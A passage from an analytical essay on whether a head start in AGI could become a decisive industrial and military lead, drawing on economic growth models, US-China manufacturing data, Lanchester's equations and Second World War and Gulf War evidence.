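Some jobs might resist automation. Binder argues that this would delay the limit on growth without making it much stricter, because workers who lost other jobs could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which people keep a quarter of all tasks, perhaps because AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised. They also assume that other goods are poor substitutes for what those people produce. Output could still rise about eightfold, or three doublings.

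Both replies assume that people can move into the jobs where the economy needs them. The last tasks to be automated might be skilled ones, such as repairing chip-making equipment, which an accountant could not learn in a few months. The 20-fold figure is reasonable over a decade, but much too high for the first two years.

An economy that doubled every year could keep growing after people had all the cars they wanted, because its output would mostly be machines, power stations and factories, which companies would buy in order to produce more. Binder adds that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. Private investors might still stop building once prices fell far enough. Governments in an arms race would not need to make a profit, so lack of demand is least likely to limit growth in the case that matters for a war.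 Erdil and Besiroglu make a related point about people who prefer human teachers or therapists. Such preferences could hold down measured GDP while energy use, chip production and military strength grew very quickly.

Regulation could slow building through permits, liability rules or limits on training AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent very fast growth, because it would have to hold worldwide for decades while the rewards for breaking it grew. They compare it with nuclear arms control, which countries have observed only imperfectly. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the Forethought interview that Grilo was commenting on, Binder argued that competition makes restraint unstable, because if one country refuses to build, another can overtake it.

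This argument is persuasive about whether rapid growth would ever happen, but less so about when. A two-year fight over permits would hardly matter to a forecast for the century, but it could use up a leader's entire head start. A government that feared losing the race might override its own rules, though, as governments have done in wartime.

### What economists disagree about

Most economists expect far less from AI. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in 2024, estimated that year that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over the next ten years. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumes AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. Their estimates do not contradict each other, because Acemoglu was asking a different question from Binder's, about how partly capable AI would affect an economy full of people.

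When economists do assume full automation, their results usually agree with Binder's. Trammell and Korinek review several kinds of model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). They find that automating all production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even if AI did no research, because machines could then reproduce themselves. If AI automated research as well, growth would accelerate.

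Other economists have fitted a model to the current boom in AI investment, without assuming that machines replace everyone. They expect long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, though with a lot of uncertainty. At that rate an economy doubles in ten years, which is much faster than rich countries usually grow but a tenth as fast as Binder's steady rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu's survey covers three arguments for explosive growth, which they define as at least 30 percent a year, and nine against. The fastest sustained growth they cite is China's, at about 10 percent a year. They consider none of the nine objections likely to prevent explosive growth alone, but several together might, so they conclude that it is about as likely as not this century if AI automates nearly everything. This is much weaker support for a decisive industrial lead than it may seem, because an economy growing by 30 percent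 a year takes 2.6 years to double, and "this century" leaves more than seventy years for such growth to begin.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but expect the speed of the transformation to depend on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked.

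Binder replies that AI able to do any job would spread more like skilled workers arriving than like a new machine that people have to learn to use, because a company can give a new employee a task without redesigning itself. Binder also points out that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few extra years of adoption would make little difference to the forecast.

The comparison with skilled workers works well for software but less well for a mine or a steelworks, where someone has to install the robots and decide who is liable when they fail. A delay of a few years would matter a great deal in a race. Even if Kapoor and colleagues are wrong about the next thirty years, they could be right about the two or three that decide whether an early lead in AI becomes an industrial one.

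### How to tell a one-year doubling from a ten-year one

A ten-year doubling time is difficult to get from Binder's model once robots do all the work. Even if every mine and oil well needed twenty times as much equipment, the model's economy would double in about four years. A ten-year doubling time would mean that automation was incomplete, that people reinvested little of the output, or that the tables had missed a bottleneck. Evidence on those points would be more useful than another test of what AI can do on a computer.

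One measure researchers could start tracking now is the number of hours of human labour that go into a finished robot, including those of the miners, steelworkers and chip engineers who supply the parts. If those hours fell by 95 percent and kept falling, Binder's assumption would be close to true. If they fell by half and stopped, output might double once before the shortage of workers returned.

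Building times would also help in estimating how fast an economy could double. If a company with unlimited money and the best AI still needed three years to build a chip factory or a power station, an economy that depended on them could not double every year for long. Robot prices are another clue. Buyers would bid far above $30,000 for a robot that paid for itself in six weeks, and Binder expects machine tools and other physical goods to become more expensive at first as investors compete for them.

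Rapid growth in sales of humanoid robots is weak evidence that the whole economy will double quickly, because a small industry can draw on a much larger economy. Flat electricity output is weak evidence against fast doubling, at least early on, because it rises slowly in Binder's model even when everything goes well. Machine-tool output should respond much sooner. If it had grown by only a fifth two years after robots became able to do every factory job, the economy would be far from doubling every year.

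## How a head start in AI becomes a lead in industrial output

If two countries automate their industry in the same way but one starts earlier, a short formula gives the difference in their output:

leader's output ÷ rival's output = (leader's starting size ÷ rival's starting size) × 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

The leader's output as a multiple of the rival's is 2 raised to the number of times the leader's output doubles before the rival starts. In Binder's example, output doubles every year, so a two-year head start gives two doublings, or four times the rival's production. A six-month head start would give half a doubling, or 1.4 times. Once the rival is growing at the same rate, the ratio stays constant however large both economies become.

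The next table shows what a head start is worth to a country that begins at the same size as its rival.

| Head start | Output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.07 |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1.15 |

A smaller starting size can cancel a head start. If industrial output doubles every year, a leader that starts with half its rival's industry needs a one-year head start to draw level. A two-year head start gives it twice the rival's output, instead of the four times it would have if both had started at the same size.

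The lead time in this formula is a lead in automating industry, which may be shorter than the lead in AI. If a country reached AGI a year early but lost eight months to permit disputes, it would have a four-month lead in industry. Output also grows more slowly in the early years than it does later at the steady rate. In Binder's model of the transition, the first doubling takes at least 2.4 years, so a country with a two-year lead would at first have less than 1.8 times its rival's output. Its advantage would approach four times only after output in both countries was doubling every year.

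If both sides put the same share of output into weapons, a two-year lead would give the leader four times as many drones as its rival, and a six-month lead would give it 1.4 times as many. Under Lanchester's square law, four times as many drones can offset a quality advantage of 16 to 1, while 1.4 times as many can offset only 2 to 1. A two-year lead could therefore decide a war that a six-month lead would not.

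### Steady growth and accelerating growth

If growth accelerates, the ratio between two countries keeps widening. In the essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size, t is time, and k determines how strongly size raises the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.1 and two countries start at sizes 1 and 0.8.

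| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

Under steady growth the ratio would have stayed at 1.25. The advantage from an early start also grows over time under this equation. If two countries each start at size 1, but one starts one unit of time earlier, the leader has 1.2 times the follower's output at time 5 and twice as much at time 9.

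Most of the divergence happens shortly before time 10, when the equation gives the larger country infinite output. Actual growth would have to slow before then. If it slowed at time 8, the larger country would have a little over twice the smaller one's output, which is far from world domination. Davidson accepts that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to reach the vast majority of world output this way. He thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible with the best possible technology.

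In Davidson's account, growth accelerates because more output pays for more AI and robots, which then do more work and improve technology faster. Binder's model leaves out new technology, so a large economy doubles no faster than a small one. The small economy has fewer factories to do the building, but it also has fewer to copy. The larger country can grow faster only if it learns or discovers things that do not reach the smaller one.

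### Why a leader would need half of world output

The hyperbolic equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade can grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country automated at the same time and the other countries traded among themselves, their combined economy would outgrow that of the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

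Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold by leading in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share cannot rise eightfold. The comparison works only if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, which would change the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73 percent of the total. If output doubled every year, this would take a three-year lead over the rest of the world, and reaching 50 percent would take a 19-month lead. A bloc of the United States and its allies would have an easier task, since it already produces more than half of world output.

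No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. To make advanced chips on its own, for example, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography. Davidson replies that if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. That country could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

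This reply assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose the United States has 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world has 40 percent. If the break cuts American output to a third and everyone else's to half, both sides end up with equal output. If output doubles every year, losing two-thirds of it also sets a country back 19 months, longer than many of the leads that analysts discuss.

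Another objection is that a bloc outgrowing the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 people out of 100 could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson finds the objection weak for a single country, whose government could stop a faction from splitting off, and for allies who share an ideology. It seems stronger for an alliance in which one member owns most of the AI.

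A leader could also use a temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could keep its lead after others had copied its technology. Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) describes Avi Parrack and Davidson discussing whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. But launch capacity would not make up for a lack of factories in the first few years, when an industrial lead would be starting to form.

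### Could rivals copy the technology in time?

Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of inventions to other countries by trade, copying, hiring or theft, the most convincing objection. Copying is usually easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. Diffusion also limits the lead in the head-start formula. If output doubled every year and a rival of equal size could copy every advance within four months, the leader would never have more than 1.26 times the rival's output, even if it made every discovery.

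AI has spread quickly so far. Davidson writes that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing that performance improved with more computation at the time of use, which made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Robots and chips would also be hard to keep secret, since a foreign buyer could take them apart.

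The leader's own companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and AI that designs products and directs workers is worth more with access to them. Davidson, for instance, expects American AI to instruct workers in German factories, so that many of the new robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. A ban on selling this AI abroad would cost American companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

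To outgrow the world, a leader would therefore have to restrict its own exports. Davidson thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* raises the possibility that AI will separate rich and poor countries as the industrial revolution did, and describes a current American plan to establish "global dominance through technology exports". Such exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they would also help those countries automate.

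Spies can help a rival catch up, but not always quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, notes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise anyway. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo argues that if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and spying would not keep pace, because people would still be doing them. A delay of a few months would then set a rival back as much as a delay of decades once did. Kokotajlo later added a note that the post's original argument contained a big mistake, so this point is better judged on its own.

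### Could a small state win?

In an online discussion of the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo went further and argued that "even a small nation" could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large head start in using AI to improve AI. He thought a lead of years would certainly be enough and a lead of months might be, provided other countries did not attack the nation or impose a very strong embargo on it.

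Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, because a copier also has a product to study. Kokotajlo answered that this holds only if the copier has equally good AI. Without it, he argued, German engineers would need months or years to understand an AI-designed machine, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson conceded that a six-month gap could be very large while AI was improving at its fastest. But he argued that once software progress slowed, Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's and could still catch up if industry took many more years to grow.

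This disagreement depends largely on how quickly industrial output doubles. A state with 1 percent of world output needs 6.6 more doublings than everyone else to match their combined output. That takes a lead of more than six and a half years if output doubles every year, 20 months if it doubles every three months, and less than seven months if it doubles every month. Kokotajlo's argument therefore works only if industry grows several times faster than Binder's central estimate, almost from the beginning. Kokotajlo gave the example of Israel with a six-month lead, but admitted the example would fail if the United States had ten times as much computing power.

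Binder makes a more modest claim, that a small state with automated industry could have far more firepower than a populous state without it. This is easier to accept because the populous state has not automated. Automation would make population matter less, but a small country would still start with few machine tools and power stations.

Davidson applies the same arithmetic to a single company. If it bought $1 trillion worth of factories and robots and doubled them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion worth, more than the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson considers this unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to intervene. The company would also depend on suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with a competitor.

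### Where the United States and China start

China has the larger industrial base. It produces roughly 28 percent of the world's manufacturing output by value, compared with about 17 percent for the United States, according to World Bank data in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). *A New Study Finds the US Share of Global Manufacturing Will Fall* (ITIF, 2025) reports that the United Nations' industrial development agency projects a drop in the American share to 11 percent by 2030.

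The next table puts the current shares into the head-start formula, assuming that output doubles every year.

| Head start | US output ÷ Chinese output if the US leads | Chinese output ÷ US output if China leads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 6.6 |

The United States would need a lead of nearly nine months just to match China's output, or 17 months if output doubled every two years. The strongest AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. However, a Stanford report cited by Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace's site, found that the gap had essentially closed, even though American private investment in AI was more than twenty times as large as China's. At its present length, the American lead would probably not make up for the country's smaller industrial base.

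The difference is much smaller in advanced industries. ITIF's *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026) puts China's share of world output in these industries at 24.9 percent and the United States' share at 22.3 percent. On those numbers, a two-month lead would be enough. But the figures include IT services, where the United States is strongest and which produce no drones. China has the larger share of every advanced industry except IT services, pharmaceuticals and what ITIF calls other transportation.

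China's lead is widest in robots. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). American factories installed almost 38,500, about a ninth as many. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* reports that Chinese manufacturers' share of the country's installations rose from 30 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2024. It slipped to 55 percent in 2025.

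The United States may have more robots per factory worker than China. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gives 307 per 10,000 manufacturing employees in the United States and 166 in China, although IFR's earlier figures for China were far higher. But the total number of robots and the ability to make them matter more for building new factories quickly.

The same pattern appears in the parts for drones and humanoid robots. According to Vision of Humanity, summarising an argument by former Airbus employee Andreas Urbanski, Chinese companies had close to 90 percent of the humanoid market in 2025. Two of them sold more than 5,000 robots each, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. China also makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot joints, and has tightened its export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025.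 If China stopped selling magnets, American factories could be unable to finish drones even if they had every other part.

The United States has advantages in self-driving software and, through its allies, in the most advanced chips. In Binder's model, small industries such as machine tools can double in months when they draw heavily on money and materials from the rest of the economy, so a country could fill some gaps quickly. America's shortage of robot factories might last a year or two rather than decades. But China could expand its own factories during that time, and it would start with more engineers and suppliers who already do this work.

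All of these figures describe industry that people still run. The IFR expects AI to spread widely through industrial robots over the next five to ten years, and does not expect humanoids to become general factory workers in the near or medium term. AGI might bring both changes much sooner. If it doesn't, a rival would have years to close a gap of a few months in AI before the gap could affect industrial output.

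### Could an authoritarian state lose the race to AGI and still win?

In a podcast for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that authoritarian states have a structural advantage in automating industry. Such a government could hold down consumption, override local objections and order companies to build factories that weren't yet profitable.

A country that holds down consumption to reinvest more of its output can overcome a rival's head start. Binder estimates that an automated economy doubles in ten and a half months if it reinvests everything and in 20 months if it reinvests half. Suppose a democracy reinvests half its output, and an authoritarian rival of equal size starts a year later but reinvests everything. The rival would overtake the democracy about 13 months after starting. If the democracy were the United States and the rival were China, with their present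 manufacturing shares, the United States would not catch up even with a one-year head start. These examples overstate the advantage because no government could reinvest everything, but even a moderate difference in reinvestment could cancel a lead of several months.

Some historical evidence supports an authoritarian advantage. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020), in *Regimes and Industrialization*, compared most of the world's countries over 200 years, using measures such as railway freight and steel production. They concluded that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do significantly better than democracies. But this result is an average over many poor countries that were adopting existing technology with human workers, so it may not apply to rich countries that are automating. China's rise also depended heavily on foreign trade and market reforms.

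Planned economies have often wasted resources because officials lacked information that prices help to reveal about what factories and consumers need. AGI could reduce this problem by calculating what each factory needs. Consumers' wants would be harder to determine, but a government that was mainly building machine tools and drones could largely ignore them.

Public consent for automated factories could be difficult to win. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Opponents commonly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Automated factories and their power stations would raise the same complaints on a larger scale, while offering few permanent jobs.

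These votes are good evidence that local opposition can block particular sites, but weaker evidence that it could stop a national programme. Binder points out that if one state bans robots, the factories can move to another. In the Second World War, democracies rationed consumer goods and took control of factories because most people accepted that the danger was real. A race to AGI might not produce such agreement until the rival's lead was visible. The authoritarian advantage therefore seems most plausible in the first year or two, which is also when a short lead in AI would matter most.

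### Would twice the output mean 30 years of better technology?

Economic history is probably the basis for the idea, from the same Forethought podcast, that having twice a rival's GDP could bring a 30-year technological lead. Davidson notes elsewhere that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. At that pace, a rival with half the leader's output would need about 30 years to reach the leader's current level.

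This cannot be right as a general rule. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, which is three doublings, but the United States is not 90 years ahead of Britain in technology. Technology spreads between the two countries, and part of the difference in output comes from the United States having more people. Output can also double without new technology, as it does in Binder's model, and a country that got ahead in that way would have twice as many drones of the same kind.

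The claim is more plausible if AI does the research and the leader keeps its discoveries secret. A larger economy could then run more AI researchers and more experiments. Suppose two countries start with the same technology, and each year AI lets the slower one make what used to be ten years' worth of progress and the faster one twenty. After three years, the faster country would be 30 years ahead. Such a lead would probably take longer to build, since twice as much research usually brings less than twice as many advances.

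A real 30-year lead could be an enormous advantage in battle. Kokotajlo argues that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer side, and that the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. But those comparisons are between fleets that already existed. A country that compressed 30 years of research into three would have had only three years to produce the new designs, so much of its arsenal would still be older weapons.

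## Turning factory output into usable military force

A country that makes four times as many drones as its rival gains nothing in battle until people or machines arm the drones, test them, move them within range and find targets for them. AI and robots would shorten some of these steps far more than others.

### From the assembly line to the front

Factories that make civilian goods have to switch to making weapons. The United States took about three years to do this on a national scale in the Second World War. Its military spending rose from 2 percent of national income in 1940 to 43 percent in 1943 (Harrison 1998, *The economics of World War II*). Robots could switch faster than human workers because engineers can send a new program to a whole plant at once, but the plant would still need new moulds, tools and parts.

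Some drone parts come from quite different factories. If each of a million drones carries two kilograms of explosive, chemical plants have to supply 2,000 tonnes of it, because a converted car factory cannot make it. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, points out in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that the United States also depends on China for drone batteries. Steckler cites one manufacturer who says that drones cost 100 times as much to build in the United States because American weapons may not use Chinese components. American factory workers also earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. Replacing workers with robots would remove the difference in wages, but not the shortage of parts.

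Cheap weapons can be tested quickly. Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a drone before 2022, and now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a drone fails at the front, "we simply stop using it". An army cannot treat a missile interceptor that way. The American THAAD interceptor had its first tests in 1995 and entered service in 2008. AI could run many tests in simulation, but a simulation includes only the enemy tactics its designers thought of. The American Switchblade drone did badly in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for Russian jamming.

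One large cargo ship could carry a million small drones, which would weigh 10,000 tonnes at ten kilograms each. It is harder to get the ship safely into a port within the enemy's range and then distribute the drones to thousands of units. Steckler writes that the American military has no system yet for tracking, storing and moving batteries in such quantities under harsh conditions. Shortages of minor equipment can also hold up a large force. Ukraine is short of the catapults that launch bigger drones, and each catapult breaks after about twenty launches.

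### Targets and permission to fire

AI has already made finding targets much faster. Computer vision raised the number of targets American analysts could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude to the military's Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, so they could apparently process targets much faster than they could strike them. Steckler adds that American forces struggled to get a good strategic result from the strikes, so a longer list of targets would probably not have helped much.

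Software can also make each drone more effective. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate by the think tank CSIS that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This has about the same effect as building five times as many drones, a larger gain than a two-year head start would provide if output doubled every year. One Ukrainian company sells the necessary module for $300. The strikes are still imprecise, and a rival could quickly copy such a cheap improvement, but a country behind in production could gain a lot from it.

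Getting permission to fire can take longer than finding the target. American pilots reported waiting about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Commanders can relax the rules for approving strikes overnight if they accept more mistakes, so this delay depends more on political choices than on technology. Coordinating thousands of drones is more of a technical problem. In Ukraine, units often jam or shoot down their own side's drones because so many share the same airspace and radio frequencies. AI could probably help if different units' systems could exchange data.

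### Stocks and replacement rates

Lanchester's equations leave out production. To add it to the square law, let L and R be the numbers of drones that the leader and its rival have, and p_L and p_R the numbers that their factories deliver each month. Each drone destroys k enemy drones a month:

dL/dt = p_L − kR

dR/dt = p_R − kL

Subtracting one equation from the other shows how the leader's advantage in numbers changes:

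d(L − R)/dt = (p_L − p_R) + k(L − R)

If the leader starts with fewer drones, it loses more of them each month than its rival does. When its advantage in monthly production is larger than those extra losses, the gap closes and the leader eventually wins. Otherwise the gap widens until the leader has nothing left. The winner is therefore the side with the larger value of

stock + monthly production ÷ k

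Suppose the rival has 100,000 drones and makes 5,000 a month, while the leader has 50,000 and makes 20,000 a month. The result depends on how fast the two sides destroy each other's drones.

| Time a drone takes to destroy one enemy drone | Leader's stock and production | Rival's stock and production | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50,000 + 40,000 = 90,000 | 100,000 + 10,000 = 110,000 | Rival wins in about 2 months |
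| 4 months | 50,000 + 80,000 = 130,000 | 100,000 + 20,000 = 120,000 | Leader wins in about 11 months |

In a fast war, existing weapons stocks determine the result before the country with more industry can build enough to catch up. A country with more industry but fewer weapons would therefore try to prolong the fighting, and its rival would try to end it early.

Stocks of one-way drones run down faster than these equations imply, because each drone is lost after one flight even if nobody shoots it down. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims for 300,000 by 2027, which would last about 33 days at that rate.

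More sophisticated weapons might run out even sooner. In a Hoover Institution interview (2026), Christian Brose discussed his earlier warning that a war with China would exhaust America's most important munitions in days. Brose is president of Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but one of his examples is hard to dismiss. From 2016 to 2026, American spending on the JASSM cruise missile doubled while production rose by only 14 percent. Brose blames complicated designs that highly trained specialists assemble largely by hand. Robots could replace some of those specialists, but engineers would probably have to redesign the missiles before anyone could make them in very large numbers.

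### What happened in the Second World War

The Second World War is the best historical test of whether production decides long wars. The table uses Harrison's figures, with GDP in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Country | GDP in 1942 | Highest military share of national income | Combat aircraft made, 1942–44 | Tanks and self-propelled guns made, 1942–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,235 | 45% (1944) | 153,100 | 86,000 |
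| Britain | 353 | 55% (1943) | 61,600 | 20,700 |
| Soviet Union | 274 | 61% (1942–43) | 84,800 | 77,500 |
| Germany | 417 | 70% (1943) | 65,000 | 35,200 |
| Japan | 197 | 76% (1944) | 40,700 | 2,400 |
| Italy | 145 | 23% (1941) | 8,900 | 2,000 |

In the Second World War, the Allies made 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and 4.7 times as many tanks. Harrison concludes that economics determined the outcome, but only from 1942 onwards. Before that, Germany and Japan won huge victories over richer opponents through surprise, speed and skill. In 1939 the combined GDP of Britain and France, excluding their empires, was about 18 percent larger than that of Germany and Austria, yet Germany conquered France within a year. The Allies' greater resources mattered because Britain and the Soviet Union held out long enough for their factories, and America's, to produce weapons in quantity.

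Harrison thinks Germany and Japan also had better fighting units and would have kept winning if numbers had been equal. The British and Americans could be sure of winning only after they had built up a three-to-one advantage over the forces they faced.

Mobilisation in the Second World War was fast by peacetime standards, but slow compared with the leads people discuss in AI. The Soviet Union moved 44 percent of its national product from civilian to military uses in two years. Britain's fastest two-year shift was 38 percent, America's about 32 percent and Germany's 29 percent. Japan managed 43 percent, but only between 1942 and 1944, when it was already losing. American factories made 1,400 combat aircraft in December 1941 and did not average 6,200 a month until 1944.

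The share of output that goes into weapons can matter as much as the total. A leader that has four times its rival's output but devotes only 10 percent of it to weapons will produce fewer weapons than a rival that devotes half. Harrison notes that this share hardly mattered for Italy, which was too small to compete with Britain and the United States anyway, but it mattered a great deal between Germany and the Soviet Union, whose economies were closer in size.

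The Soviet Union also got more weapons from its resources than Germany did. In 1942 its GDP was about two-thirds of Germany's, and both countries spent a little over 60 percent of national income on the war. Yet Soviet factories made 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns that year, while German factories made 6,200. In *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, Harrison rules out several other explanations and attributes the Soviet success to mass production. A country with advanced AI could find mass production harder, because engineers who improve a drone every week have to keep changing the production line. Flexible robots would reduce the cost of each change, but a rival that kept making one adequate design might still produce more.

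Wealth has mattered less in limited wars. North Vietnam was far poorer than the United States and still won. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, judges that the United States also lost its war with Iran, and blames its reliance on expensive, crewed weapons. In both wars, the United States used only part of its resources because its own survival was not at stake, and having more drones would not have made American voters care more about the war in Vietnam.

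### Factories under attack

Bombing destroyed less industry in the Second World War than many people assume. German production of combat aircraft nearly tripled between 1942 and 1944, from 11,600 to 34,100 a year, despite Allied air raids. According to Harrison's figures, damage to industrial buildings and equipment was 17 percent in the British and American zones of Germany and 34 percent in Japan. An automated industry that doubled every year could replace a 17 percent loss in about three months and a 34 percent loss in about seven.

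This calculation assumes that the attacker spreads the damage evenly, but it would be more effective to hit something that every factory needs. Japan and Italy suffered most from losing imports of fuel and raw materials. An automated industry would depend heavily on electricity and chips, and could not fall back on human workers if either ran short. Ukraine already uses drones with a range of up to 1,600 kilometres against Russian refineries. Ferguson reports that these attacks have forced Russia to ration fuel and ban some exports.

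Even temporary damage could decide a war between evenly matched forces. In the earlier example of a slower war, the leader wins by producing 20,000 drones a month. If the rival cut that to 10,000 at the start, the leader's total would fall from 130,000 to 90,000, below the rival's 120,000, and the leader would lose. Air defences around power stations and chip factories could therefore help the leader more than many extra attack drones.

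### Two readings of the Gulf War

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can achieve. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but he puts coalition deaths at 292 and Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the disparity to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be just as decisive.

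*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argues that technology had such a large effect in the 1991 Gulf War only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles could not stop a tank shell, and they were the only visible features in a flat desert. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force that American tanks were coming, so when the attack began, many crews were sheltering outside their vehicles.

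Researchers built a detailed computer simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in the 1991 Gulf War. They varied the Iraqis' mistakes and the Americans' technology to see how American losses would change. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 2 |
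| No warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 5 |
| Poor positions | Thermal sights and air supremacy | About 2 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Air supremacy only | 16 |
| Poor positions | Air supremacy only | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |

When the Americans had both advantages, they could win with few losses as long as the Iraqis made at least one of the two mistakes. But the Americans also needed skill. When the simulated American force arrived strung out, as a poorly trained unit might, it lost more than 25 vehicles.

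A simulation of one battle cannot settle the question, and critics have replied that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough to win. But Biddle also cites the record of the US Marines, who mostly used 1960s tanks without thermal sights and lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its modern tanks. He also cites exercises in California, where American units with those modern tanks nearly always lost to a highly skilled opposing force that simulated older Soviet tanks. Biddle later extended the argument in the book *Military Power*. According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review, the book treats how armies use their forces as the key to victory, ahead of technology and numbers.

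Biddle's argument weakens but does not refute Aschenbrenner's comparison. A rival's own AI, even one a year or two behind, could probably tell soldiers to dig in their tanks and keep watch. But it might not prevent mistakes against weapons nobody had seen before, and Biddle's results suggest that such mistakes lead to severe losses when the enemy has advanced weapons.

The war in Ukraine has revived the argument that technology is transforming warfare. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes both sides as competing to innovate and adapt faster, and presents Ukraine as the source of a change in military doctrine. This is partly compatible with Biddle's view, since doctrine concerns how armies use their weapons. However, neither the Gulf War nor Biddle's simulations provide much evidence about the effect of greater production. The coalition won with better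 weapons and better-trained soldiers, often with close to equal numbers locally.

### How well the American military absorbs drones

Steckler groups the barriers to adopting military AI into eight types: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into existing units, and human oversight. The US Army changes slowly in peacetime. For example, it took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

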